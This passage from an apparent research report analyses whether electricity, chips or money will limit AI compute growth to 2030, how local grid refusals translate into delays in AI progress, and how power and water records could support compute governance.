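The November *Outlook* also lists places where planned projects far exceed what the grid can now support: Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). In some of the main growth markets, planned projects would need more power than the whole area now uses at its peak. Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, counts 93 large AI sites with a projected capacity of around 50 GW, roughly Britain's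 peak demand. The 140 data centres proposed in Britain also total 50 GW, according to the Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET).

The IEA doesn't expect all of these projects to be built, and figures from elsewhere suggest that many won't be. Requests in Ohio were six times confirmed demand, and Malaysia expects to use about two thirds of its approved supply by 2030.

### How fast compute is growing

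Epoch AI estimates compute from chip sales. The capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, when buyers rushed to get H100s after ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. Growth may have slowed further since then, but Epoch AI found the slowdown wasn't statistically significant. It could also be a lull between chip generations, since NVIDIA had not recorded any Rubin sales by July 2026.

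In January 2026 Epoch AI published data showing that the world's stock of AI chips had passed the equivalent of 15 million H100s. Running them all would take more than 10 GW, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, largely because newer chips suit that work better. It expects growth to slow.

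Compute at the largest single sites has grown faster than chip sales. Epoch AI finds that the record for one data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year.

| Date | Site | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Google, Papillion | 80,000 |
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1, enlarged | 200,000 |
| June 2025 | Anthropic-Amazon, New Carlisle | 300,000 |
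| September 2026 | Colossus 2 | about 1.2 million |

The last row is inferred from power. Epoch AI's September 2026 ranking put Colossus 2, in Memphis, Tennessee, first in the world with about 946 MW of IT power, twice that of the Johor campus at Nusajaya. At the 1,300 H100-equivalents per megawatt typical of Blackwell chips, that is 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Doubling every seven months from Colossus 1 would give 1.1 million, so the trend held for two years.

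Either growth in AI compute slows sharply by 2030 or the IEA's electricity forecast is much too low. If AI data centres triple their electricity use in five years, their use grows by 25% a year. Compute per watt improves by 34–40% a year, so compute would grow about 1.7-fold a year. Epoch AI's growth rate of 2.5-fold a year would need about 1.8 times as much power each year, or 18 times as much after five years. Starting from 10 GW, AI chips would need around 180 GW by the end of 2030. The IEA's forecast of 1,000 TWh a year for data centres of every kind averages 114 GW.

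### The evidence that power is the bottleneck

Electricity shortages have delayed the use of some chips. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in November 2025 that his biggest problem was a shortage of power and of finished buildings close to it, which could leave him with chips he couldn't plug in. Andy Jassy of Amazon had told investors that July that power was the biggest constraint, although he also mentioned chips. Bloomberg reported in November that Digital Realty and Stack Infrastructure had each built a data centre of about 48 MW in Santa Clara, California, that stood empty because the city's utility could not yet supply it.

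Developers also tend to build where grids have the least spare capacity. About half of the data centres under development will be at least 200 MW, and many are next to existing clusters, according to IEA figures in Dataconomy (2025). A grid connection in Northern Virginia can take up to a decade.

Buying a gas power station instead means joining another queue, for turbines. Gas is expected to supply around 60% of the electricity for large American data centres in 2030, according to *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (Kitson, 2026). GE Vernova, one of three companies that make most large gas turbines, expected its orders and reservations to reach 80 GW by the end of 2025. That is four years of output at the 20 GW a year it planned to reach in mid-2026, and data centres are only some of its customers. The IEA reports that the supply of turbines and transformers tightened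 over the past year.

In an October 2025 letter to the White House, OpenAI used these shortages to argue that the United States should build 100 GW of new generating capacity a year. It pointed out that China had added 429 GW in 2024, while the United States had added 51 GW. OpenAI would benefit from public spending on the grid, but the comparison is fair. China's case also shows that electricity is not enough, because the country has far more new power than its AI companies can use, while American export controls leave them short of advanced chips.

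### The evidence that chips run out first

AI companies can afford to pay far more for electricity than they do now. The table below spreads the cost of a site with 1 GW of IT power over its life. It uses Epoch AI's building costs and leaves out interest and staff. It assumes that servers last five years and the building lasts fifteen, with a PUE of 1.2, an average draw of 70% and an electricity price of $80 per megawatt-hour.

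| | Upfront cost | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Servers and networking | $26 billion | $5.2 billion |
| Building, cooling and electrical equipment | $12 billion | $0.8 billion |
| Electricity | | $0.6 billion |

Electricity makes up about 9% of the yearly cost of compute, so doubling its price would raise that cost by only about 9%. Idle servers cost an owner far more, so it makes sense to pay a high price to get power sooner.

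Epoch AI applied this reasoning to the United States in *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (2025). It argued that gas plants, solar farms with batteries and flexible grid connections could together supply the power for AI's growth until 2030, and that companies would pay the extra cost because electricity is a small part of the total bill. It argued this even though it had projected, in a report with EPRI earlier that year, that American AI data centres would need more than 50 GW by 2030, up from about 5 GW.

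The argument about price is sound, but when turbine factories are fully booked, a higher price can't increase this year's output and mostly determines which customer gets the next turbine. Flexible connections also seem to offer less than they did before EPRI's November 2026 modelling. The argument for gas and solar is stronger, because AI companies can outbid other turbine buyers, and solar farms and batteries are faster to build than large gas plants.

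Chip makers also face shortages. An AI processor needs *advanced packaging*, in which a factory mounts the processor and several stacks of fast memory side by side on one base. Few factories can do this or make the memory. SK Hynix, the largest maker of such memory, said in October 2025 that it had sold its entire output for 2026. The IEA now lists memory and advanced packaging, along with turbines, transformers and grid connections, as causes of delay.

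In January 2026 C.C. Wei, who runs TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, told investors the opposite of what Nadella had said. Wei had asked the large cloud companies whether they would have enough electricity. They told him that they had started planning for it years before and that TSMC's output was the bottleneck. Wei had just announced a large increase in investment and needed to justify it, but he was reporting what he had heard from the companies that pay for the power.

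The two accounts are compatible. A cloud company orders its chips a year or more ahead and its grid connections many years ahead, so it can easily have too many of one and too few of the other. If a single company has chips in storage, either its planning went wrong or one utility was late, but that doesn't mean the world has more chips than it can power.

The growth rates suggest that chip supply has limited the world total more than electricity so far. If unpowered chips had been piling up for long, buyers would have cut their orders, yet sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year and the largest sites kept to their trend. This evidence is indirect because Epoch AI counts chips sold and cannot see how many are switched on. Its figures would not show a delay of a few months between delivering chips and powering them.

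### Money

Investors may stop funding new data centres before chips or power run out. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* shows that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. Beyond that point they have to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings to build more. The IEA warns that growth in data centres will depend on market sentiment and the returns investors expect.

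The IEA expects about $4 trillion of investment in data centres by 2030, after $565 billion in 2025, with three quarters of the new money going to AI sites, according to 东方财富网's *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. At $38 billion per gigawatt, $4 trillion would buy about 105 GW of IT capacity if none of it went on replacing old servers. Growth of 2.5-fold a year until 2030 would need about 140 GW more IT capacity for AI alone, which would cost over $5 trillion. Under the IEA's forecast, there would therefore be too little money for that growth, as well as too little electricity.

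Lenders are reluctant to finance a site without a firm date for its electricity, and utilities want proof of financing before they build a line.

### What Epoch AI expected in 2024

In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (August 2024), Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI examined whether the computing used to train the largest models could keep growing about fourfold a year until the end of the decade. They considered four possible limits: power, chip production, training data, and signal delays in ever larger networks of chips. They concluded that a training run of 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> operations would probably be feasible by 2030, and that power and chips were the tightest limits.

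Their estimate of the power needed started from Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that took about 27 MW to train. The 2030 run would be 5,000 times larger. They expected chips to become four times as efficient, a simpler number format to save another factor of two, and training to last three times as long, which together reduce the power needed by a factor of 24:

27 MW × 5,000 ÷ 24 ≈ 5,600 MW, or roughly 6 GW

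They estimated that one campus might get 1 to 5 GW by 2030, too little for a training run that followed the trend. They thought a run spread over many American sites could draw between 2 and 45 GW, a wide range that reflects how uncertain the grid's future was in 2024.

Companies have since built large sites faster than the study required. At a peak PUE of 1.2 to 1.4, Colossus 2 needs 1.1 to 1.3 GW in total, which puts it at the bottom of the study's 2030 range about four years early. If the power used by a training run grew at a steady percentage rate from 27 MW to 6 GW, a run in September 2026 would draw about 200 MW. Colossus 2 has nearly five times that in IT power, although its owner does not have to use all of it for one run.

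Chip production is also ahead of the study's forecast. The study projected that factories could supply 100 million H100-equivalents for training by 2030. The world had 15 million in total at the start of 2026, and at 2.5-fold growth a year it would have 100 million in early 2028, though much of that would serve users rather than train models.

It is unclear whether the last step, from 1 GW to 6 GW, will be as quick. Developers built the first gigawatt partly with turbines already on the market and unused grid capacity. In 2025, Epoch AI and EPRI still expected the largest training runs to draw 4 to 16 GW by 2030, and no site is close to that.

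### Training one model at several sites

A company that cannot get 6 GW at one site can train a model across several. Google trained Gemini Ultra this way in 2023, and OpenAI did the same with GPT-4.5, released in 2025. In November 2025 Microsoft announced that it would run its new Atlanta site together with one in Wisconsin, some 1,100 km away, over a dedicated fibre network.

In the simplest method, every site holds a copy of the model and works on a different batch of text. After each step, the sites exchange the changes they want to make to the model's internal numbers, average them, and start the next step from the same updated copy. Suppose the model has 5 trillion numbers of 16 bits each, and a step takes 30 seconds:

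5 trillion × 16 bits = 80 terabits per exchange

80 terabits ÷ 3 seconds ≈ 27 terabits per second

A link of 27 terabits per second in each direction would complete the exchange in 3 seconds, a tenth of the 30-second step. One pair of modern optical fibres can carry about that much traffic, and a long-distance cable usually holds dozens of pairs. Distance adds little delay, since a signal needs at least 48 milliseconds for a round trip of 4,800 km each way.

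In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* (2025), Epoch AI described a 10 GW training run across about two dozen American sites, connected by nearly 5,000 km of fibre. Each site would need a little over 400 MW, less than the Johor campus would take from its grid. If a new fibre route costs $100,000 per kilometre, an illustrative figure, the network would cost about $500 million. The sites would cost more than $300 billion, so even a network ten times as expensive would add less than 2%. Splitting a run across sites was easier still by September 2026, because five or six sites the size of Colossus 2 could supply the 6 GW run described in Epoch AI's 2024 study.

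Other methods need much less bandwidth between sites. With DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers described in 2023, each site trains alone for hundreds of steps before the sites combine their results. In the researchers' tests, this cut communication 500-fold without making the model worse. But those models were far smaller than today's largest, and companies have published little about how well the method works at full scale.

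Small sites gain least from the simple method. Each must exchange updates to the whole model however few chips it contributes, so a 50 MW hall needs the same 27 terabits per second of bandwidth as a 1 GW campus. If one site switches off for a grid emergency, the others must either wait or continue without its share of the work, which makes a flexible grid connection harder to use. Splitting the job across sites also saves no electricity. A company can use 400 MW at each of 25 sites, but each site still needs its own substation, lines and permission to connect.

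## How should a compute forecast account for local limits?

Many forecasts of AI progress start from compute, because its growth has been fairly steady for a decade or more. Forecasters extend a trend in chips, money or power, then estimate what AI systems could do with that much compute. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, from September 2025, extends the trends in compute, money and power together. If they continue, the largest models of 2030 would need hundreds of billions of dollars, gigawatts of electricity and 1,000 times the compute of the largest models in 2025.

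Predicting AI's abilities from compute is harder. Early forecasters used the human brain as a yardstick. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) recounts that Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that AI would match people by 2010, then in 1999 moved the date to 2040. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, which estimated the compute needed to train something like a brain, gave a median of 2050. The 2025 model instead extrapolates from AI systems' results on coding tasks.

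Most of these forecasts count *effective compute*, which treats a better algorithm as if it were extra chips. If a new algorithm gets the same result with half the computing, effective compute doubles. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies the gains from better hardware, more spending and better algorithms to estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year.

Local limits enter between the purchase of a chip and the day someone switches it on. A forecast built on chip sales or spending skips that step, and one built on national power supply misses the full substation. A forecaster can put the step back like this:

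1. Sort each hub's planned sites by stage, and estimate what share of each stage will be running by the forecast date.
2. Convert the resulting megawatts to compute.
3. For each region, take the smallest of three amounts: the chips buyers can get, the chips powered sites can hold, and the chips investors will pay for.
4. Let part of the blocked compute move to regions with spare power.
5. Express what no region can run as a share of the world total.
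6. Turn that share into a delay.

### How much of a pipeline gets built

The best evidence on how much proposed data-centre capacity gets built comes from the United States. Wood Mackenzie expects utilities to commit to only 28% of the 1,066 GW that developers have requested for data centres, according to the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Most Data Center Power Requests May Never Materialize* (2026). The share varies by region, and Techstrong.it cites reports that roughly half the applications to PJM, Virginia's grid operator, are credible, but that far fewer are in Texas.

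A site may be far from running when a utility commits to supply it. Wood Mackenzie's earlier *US utilities have committed to 116 GW of large load capacity growth* counted only 17 GW of disclosed capacity under construction. The firm also thinks total American data-centre capacity may reach 110 GW by 2030, as Energy Connects' *AI Power-Gear Spending in US Surging Up to $65 Billion* (2026) reported. That total includes sites already running, so less than a tenth of the requested power would be in use by then. A realisation rate therefore means little without a date. A rate of 28% is a reasonable guess at the share of requested power that utilities will commit to supply, but it is far too high for the share that will be in use in 2030.

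Reported delays are hard to interpret. *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) reported in July that up to half of the year's planned capacity could open late. SemiAnalysis objects that almost all the capacity in this count was at the "announced" stage, often without financing, grid studies or equipment orders, and was never going to open in 2026. Its own model puts those projects in 2028 or later. If SemiAnalysis is right, halving the capacity under construction would be a large forecasting error, but leaving announced projects at their advertised dates would be a larger one.

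Realisation rates also change when utilities change their rules. Some utilities now ask for large upfront payments and collateral, and S&P Global (2025) found that requests had begun to fall at some of them, including American Electric Power's subsidiary in Ohio. A shorter queue of serious applicants should have a higher realisation rate, so a rate from 2024 will understate how much of a 2027 queue gets built.

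Suppose a hub has 16 GW on paper. The percentages here are illustrative:

| Stage | Maximum demand | Share running in 2030 | Running in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already operating | 1 GW | 100% | 1.0 GW |
| Under construction | 2 GW | 90% | 1.8 GW |
| Power contract signed, no building yet | 3 GW | 50% | 1.5 GW |
| Requested or announced | 10 GW | 5% | 0.5 GW |
| Total | 16 GW | | 4.8 GW |

EPRI's weights, which are higher for advanced and early projects, would give about 6.3 GW. Either way, the total is well under half of the headline figure. Most of the uncertainty is in the bottom row, where raising the weight by five percentage points adds half a gigawatt.

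### From megawatts to chips in use

The 4.8 GW is still maximum demand, and customers will not draw all of it. If they have installed equipment for 70% of it by 2030, or 3.4 GW, a peak PUE of 1.4 leaves an IT load of 2.4 GW. If half of that load is for AI, the hub has 1.2 GW of AI computing, which is 1.6 million H100-equivalents with Blackwell chips or about 3 million with Rubin.

A compute forecast depends about as much on the year owners install the chips as on the realisation rates. A hub that opens late may recover part of its lost compute because it will install newer chips. The forecast also depends on the share of capacity used for AI, which operators rarely publish.

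### The smallest of three amounts

A world total can hide a local shortage. In this example each unit is 1% of the AI chips that buyers can get worldwide:

| | Hub with a full grid | Everywhere else | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips buyers can get | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Chips powered sites can hold | 4 | 100 | 104 |
| Chips investors will pay for | 12 | 95 | 107 |
| Chips running | 4 | 90 | 94 |

A region-by-region count leaves six of the 100 units in storage, although the last column alone suggests that the world has enough powered sites for all of them. The sites elsewhere have room for ten more units, but investors there will pay for only five more, so at most five of the six could move. If the owners move three, 97 units run and the world loses 3%.

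The share of blocked compute that moves elsewhere depends on the kind of work and on how much spare capacity other places have. Vacant data-centre space is scarce in the biggest American markets. A survey by the property firm CBRE found that only 1.4% of their 10.9 GW was vacant in the first half of 2026 (Vincent, 2026). That is about 150 MW, less than a third of the IT load at the Nusajaya campus in Johor. In the short run, most blocked compute therefore has to wait for new buildings, but over three or four years much more of it can move.

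A forecast needs to repeat the comparison for every year it covers, because the main constraint can change. A hub may lack substations in 2027, then have them in 2031 but be short of tenants or money.

### Turning a loss into a delay

Suppose the world's compute grows *g*-fold a year and local limits remove a fraction *f* of it once. The rest keeps growing at the old rate, and it regains the lost ground after *d* years, when g<sup>d</sup> = 1 ÷ (1 − f). Taking logarithms gives:

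delay in years = ln(1 ÷ (1 − f)) ÷ ln(g)

BMI's forecast for Johor, 30 TWh a year by 2031, is about 3% of the 1,000 TWh that the IEA projects for the world's data centres in 2030. If nobody built any of it, there or anywhere else, and compute grew 2.5-fold a year, the delay would be:

ln(1 ÷ 0.97) ÷ ln(2.5) = 0.0305 ÷ 0.916 = 0.033 years, or 12 days

Losing 20% of world compute would take nearly seven such hubs, and would cost about three months. The same loss costs more when growth is slower. The right-hand column uses 1.7-fold growth, roughly what the IEA's electricity forecast implies for AI:

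| Share of world compute lost once | Delay at 2.5-fold growth | Delay at 1.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 12 days | 3 weeks |
| 10% | 6 weeks | 10 weeks |
| 20% | 3 months | 5 months |
| 50% | 9 months | 16 months |

A lasting fall in the growth rate has a much larger effect. If growth drops from 2.5-fold to 2-fold a year, the world has 80% of the expected compute after one year and 41% after four (0.8⁴). It then takes another 1.3 years to reach the level expected for year four. The lag grows by nearly four months for every year of slower growth, and shrinks only if growth speeds up again.

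Rising construction times could produce that kind of slowdown even if no government refused a project. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors like to see returns on one round of spending before committing to the next, and that bigger rounds take longer. Renting a few thousand chips takes almost no time, buying tens of thousands takes about half a year, building a large data centre takes one to three years and building a new chip factory takes four to five. Epoch AI's best guess in 2025 was that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. On that basis, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2035, rather than in 2030 as the trend alone would suggest. Epoch AI says the added time could be much shorter, and xAI built its first Colossus site in 122 days. But major grid projects in Malaysia take five to ten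 years, at least as long as anything on Epoch AI's list. If developers run out of sites with spare connections, grid waits will determine how quickly they can add computing capacity.

The 12-day figure for Johor is based on the assumption that AI's share of data-centre electricity is the same everywhere. If AI instead used half of the world's data-centre electricity in 2030 and all of Johor's 30 TWh, the loss would be 6% of AI compute and the delay about 25 days. The figure also depends on Johor's chips being about as efficient as the world average, although a new hub would probably have newer ones.

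The calculation also treats all compute as equally important to AI progress. The leading AI companies used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Their compute can grow faster than the world total for a while if they take a larger share of it, so blocking a new data hall may leave a smaller cloud customer without chips and not affect the leading companies. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, Epoch AI expects the leading companies' growth to depend more directly on total production within a few years, as their share rises.

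### Common errors

Five mistakes account for many of the bad estimates.

- Reading maximum demand as load. Malaysia's largest headline figure, 23.5 GW, is 17 times what its data centres drew in August 2026. A forecaster who put 23.5 GW into the formula would find that Malaysia could hold back the whole world.
- Counting one project in several queues. Wood Mackenzie found developers applying in several places in the hope that one would pay off, according to EUCI. A 300 MW project with three applications looks like 900 MW of demand. If two utilities then refuse it, it looks like 600 MW of lost compute, even though the developer builds everything it planned.
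- Holding compute per watt constant. At the recent gain of 34% a year, a megawatt of new equipment in 2031 will do more than four times the work of a megawatt installed in 2026. The opposite mistake is to apply that gain to old halls that nobody has refitted.
- Treating a pause as permanent. A pause mostly shifts capacity to later years, and the gap may not show at first, because sites with earlier approval keep opening, as they did in Singapore.
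- Ignoring that refusals may spread together. Imagine ten hubs, each with 4% of the world's compute and a 10% chance of a halt. If each decides independently, the chance that five or more halt at once, removing at least 20% of compute, is about 1 in 600. If they all react to the same public mood, there is a 10% chance of losing 40%, which would cost nearly seven months. The average loss is 4% in both cases.

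The last of these deserves the most attention, because refusals have been increasing. Cancellations used to be rare. *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed this year* (Latitude Media) reported that Sightline Climate had counted nine, against 777 projects it was tracking. By November 2026, *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) put the planned investment halted in the third quarter at about $64 billion. At the $12 billion per gigawatt that announced values seem to imply, that is about 5 GW in three months. Many of those projects had little chance of being built anyway, but the trend undermines the assumption that a refused developer can build nearby instead. When neighbouring places refuse at the same time, more capacity is blocked and less of it can move elsewhere.

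### How slower growth would change the dates for AI milestones

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) is the most direct study of this question. It uses *time horizon*, a measure from METR, a group that tests AI systems. An AI's time horizon is the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes with a given reliability, usually 50%. From 2019 to 2025, time horizons doubled about every seven months, while the compute that companies used to develop AI also grew at a steady rate.

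Their model has two parts. An AI's time horizon depends on its training compute multiplied by the quality of its algorithms, and algorithms improve through experiments that themselves need compute. Slower compute growth therefore slows progress twice, once through smaller training runs and again through fewer experiments. When both trends are steady, the mathematics gives a simple rule:

growth in time horizon = constant × growth in compute

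In theory, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of time horizon, with both rates measured on a logarithmic scale. Whitfill and colleagues tested this by comparing small and large models within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, because models in the same family share their algorithms. Time horizon rose with training compute at a similar rate in both families, though it levelled off somewhat among the largest models. The researchers consider this consistent with the theory but not decisive.

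Whitfill and colleagues then applied the rule to OpenAI's own spending projections, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. In this forecast, AI that can do month-long tasks with 50% reliability arrives in 2033, four years later than if compute had stayed on trend. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because they come later, after more years of slow growth. The levelling off among the largest models could lengthen the delays. Including it in the model increased the delay for week-long tasks at 50% reliability from two years to seven.

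The rule also extends the delay formula to AI ability. If time horizon grows in proportion to compute, a lag in compute leads to an equal lag in ability once the slowdown has fully affected algorithms. A lasting drop in compute growth from 2.5-fold to 2-fold would lengthen the seven-month doubling time to just over nine months, and after four years AI would again be 1.3 years behind. If the rule holds, Johor's 12 days is therefore an estimate of lost AI progress as well as lost compute.

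METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa, has a different purpose but also assumes that compute growth slows. Compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then at a rate that falls gradually from 2-fold in 2030 to 1.25-fold by 2058. Even so, the median simulation has AI doing more than 99% of AI research and development work in 2032. The result depends most on how quickly software improvements get harder to find and how quickly better AI turns into more automated work. Kwa built the model in about 15 hours from what he calls educated guesses, so the date is rough. Because the baseline already includes a slowdown, subtracting refused data centres from such a forecast could count the same shortage twice.

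Forecasts also change for reasons unrelated to power. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that in early 2026 one of its forecasters moved his median date for AI that could replace a company's human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. That shift, after three months of new evidence, is about as large as the lag from four years of slower compute growth. The effect of local limits so far is small by comparison, so even a forecast that calculates it to the day shouldn't give the final date to the month.

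### Could better software make up for lost compute?

The main objection to giving these delays much weight is that algorithms keep improving whether or not a hub gets its substation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the gain from better algorithms at 2- to 6-fold a year, and *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold. In most simulations with the 2025 AI Futures model, software contributes more than half of the progress towards AI that matches people.

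The size of the effect depends on whether software progress itself needs compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms improve about 3.5-fold a year. If that continued regardless of compute, effective compute would grow 2.5 × 3.5 = 8.75-fold a year, and that figure would replace *g* in the formula:

| | Software progress slows with compute | Software improves 3.5-fold a year regardless |
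|---|---|---|
| One-off loss of 20% of compute | 3 months | 5 weeks |
| Growth of 2-fold instead of 2.5-fold for four years | 1.3 years | 5½ months |

So software progress cuts the delay by more than half at best, as long as it stays steady. The actual delay is probably between the two columns. Researchers need compute to test ideas, and Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* points out that if the most important ideas only prove useful at large scale, a compute shortage will slow their discovery. It also gives a counterexample in DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose limited hardware pushed it towards algorithms that reached the frontier with less compute.

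*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of international agreements to restrain AI, takes a middle position. It assumes that quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of research, so losing 20% of research compute would slow research by about 11%. The model also divides a company's compute among serving customers, improving its AI and making it safer. A company that loses a site can therefore protect its capabilities research by cutting the compute it uses for customers or safety work.

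A stronger version of the objection is that software progress could speed up by itself once AI systems do the research. Better AI would find better algorithms, which would make still better AI. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, from the research group Forethought, estimates that AI software has been improving faster than the research effort behind it has grown. If that stays true once AI does the research, progress would accelerate even with a fixed number of chips, and a delay in building data centres would matter much less.

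Whether fixed compute would prevent a software intelligence explosion depends on how well extra researchers can substitute for extra experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* measures this with a number, ρ (rho), from a standard economic formula. In its example, ρ is −0.2, and unlimited AI researchers with fixed compute could speed up progress at most about 32-fold. The ceiling is 2^(−1/ρ) when labour and compute have equal weight, so it falls to fourfold at ρ = −0.5 and twofold at ρ = −1. A few refused data centres would hardly matter if the ceiling were 32-fold, but compute would still limit the pace of progress if it were twofold.

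Nobody has measured ρ well at the scale of a leading AI company. Phil Trammell of Epoch AI describes another limit in a July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *The future of AI*. Even millions of automated researchers would have to divide up their work and combine the results, which may cap the pace however much compute they have. METR's model assumes there is no runaway growth. Whitfill and colleagues assume the same and say their results apply only until such a feedback loop begins. Their delay estimates are therefore most useful for the next few years, while experiments still compete for chips and people still do much of the research.

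## What do power and water limits mean for governing AI through compute?

A developer who wants 100 MW for a data centre has to sign a contract with a utility, apply for water and file building plans. Governments that ration power and water therefore collect records of where large-scale computing will happen, often years before it starts. Some researchers and officials want to oversee AI by tracking, restricting or setting conditions on the chips and data centres it needs, an approach called *compute governance*.

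### Why compute looks easier to govern than software

Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues (2024) set out the standard case for governing AI through compute in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Anyone can copy a dataset or a published algorithm at almost no cost, but a cluster of 49,000 H100s fills a large building and needs a 100 MW connection. Governments can count chips, rate their speed, and let some buyers have them while refusing others. Few companies control the supply. NVIDIA designs most AI chips, TSMC makes most of them, and a single Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines that print their finest circuits.

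Governments could use control over computing power to learn who can train powerful models, to steer chips towards some uses, or to cut off a company that breaks the rules. Sastry and colleagues warn that careless controls could invade privacy and concentrate power, and they recommend leaving small-scale computing alone.

Critics doubt that the amount of compute is a good measure of danger. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Sara Hooker (2024) argues that the relationship is uncertain and changes quickly. Smaller models often outperform larger, older ones, and developers can improve a finished model by giving it tools or more time to reason. If algorithms keep improving 3.5-fold a year, the estimate Whitfill and colleagues use, a result that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations today will take about 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> in three years, which a company could run on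 a cluster too small for anyone to notice.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) accept this in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, but point out that better algorithms help the biggest spenders too. New abilities should therefore still appear first at the companies with the most compute and spread to others later. On that view, monitoring large sites gives governments a warning period, whose length depends on how fast algorithms improve. This is useful if society can prepare defences in that time, but much less so if an ability stays dangerous once thousands of groups have it.

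### What utilities and satellites can see

| Record | What it reveals | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Grid contract | Location, maximum demand, connection date, the account holder | Whether anyone will use the power, and who |
| Electricity meter | Actual draw, hour by hour | The type of chip, AI's share of the load, the user |
| Water permit | Expected peak-day use, often the cooling method | Nearly everything about a site with dry coolers |
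| Satellite image | Building progress, cooling units, generators, substations | What stands in the halls, and whether it is switched on |

The grid contract is the most useful of these for early warning, because developers apply years ahead and have to state how much power they want. But it overstates how much they will use, because sites fill slowly and developers never build some of them.

The meter fixes that problem, but a site's power use is a poor guide to its computing capacity. A 100 MW site with Rubin racks has about 3.6 times the compute of one with H100s, and a 100 MW site full of ordinary cloud servers has almost none. An official who knew the year of the last refit could narrow the range a good deal, but operators can change the chips without changing the contract.

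Epoch AI's satellite estimates have the same weakness, because the researchers usually infer the number of chips at a site from its power. Their figure for the Johor campus at Nusajaya is a good estimate of what the halls could hold, but it would be the same if half the racks were empty or the tenant had sent its chips to another country.

Detailed power readings might at least distinguish training from serving. In *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*, Choukse and colleagues (2025) describe how thousands of chips in a training run calculate at the same moment and then wait together for one another's results, so the whole site's power draw can swing sharply within seconds. Serving follows a smoother daily curve because people send chatbot requests at different times. A half-hourly billing meter would miss the swings from training, though, and grid companies want them removed.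 Choukse and colleagues recommend smoothing them out with batteries, chip settings and filler work, which would also remove the evidence that a site is training a model.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed, Miller and Barnett, 2024) compares ten ways to check compliance with such an agreement. Satellite images, energy monitoring, customs records and tips from employees need no cooperation from the country under suspicion, but inspecting a data centre or reading reports from its chips does. Power data is most useful for deciding where to inspect, because a large site with no declared purpose is easy to spot on a grid. It works poorly below a few megawatts, where a data hall's power use looks much like that of a cold store or a small factory.

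### Colocation and the missing tenant

Most data centres in Southeast Asia add another layer between the meter and the user. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, puts the colocation share there at 84%, whereas American companies built 48% of their country's live capacity for their own use. In a colocation building the utility's customer is the landlord, so even perfect utility records can identify only the landlord. The landlord rents a hall to a tenant, who may own or lease the servers and may sell computing time to a third company.

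There is no public data on the tenants of data centres in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. Using the owners and tenants she could identify, the economist Garcia Herrero estimates that 32% of live capacity in these countries is linked to China. If every unknown tenant were Chinese, the share would be 63%. If both figures use the same total, the tenants of almost a third of the capacity are not publicly known.

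Neither number measures Chinese AI computing. The 32% includes buildings that Chinese-linked companies own, regardless of who rents them, and some of the halls run online shops and social media. The 63% is a ceiling that Garcia Herrero does not expect to be the true figure. She puts Malaysia and Thailand both above 45%, but does not make clear whether that is a base case. The two biggest Chinese-linked operators, Bridge and DayOne, own 35% of the capacity of the region's ten largest operators, and their main link to China is one tenant, ByteDance.

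Cloud companies could close much of this gap. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues, 2024) proposes that companies renting out compute should check who their customers are, keep records and report unusually large jobs, much as banks do with payments. A cloud company can tell how many chips a customer uses and for how long without reading the customer's data, though training a language model and simulating the weather may produce the same pattern of use. A landlord who rents out only floor space and power knows much less, so the rule would have to apply to the tenant who owns the servers.

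Utilities and planning offices could ask for the same information before they grant a connection, when they have the most leverage. Singapore comes closest to doing this, because its agencies already judge what each project will do. Johor's committee of 20 agencies reviews electricity, water and efficiency, and has had no reason to ask what the tenants will compute.

### The American rule of November 2026

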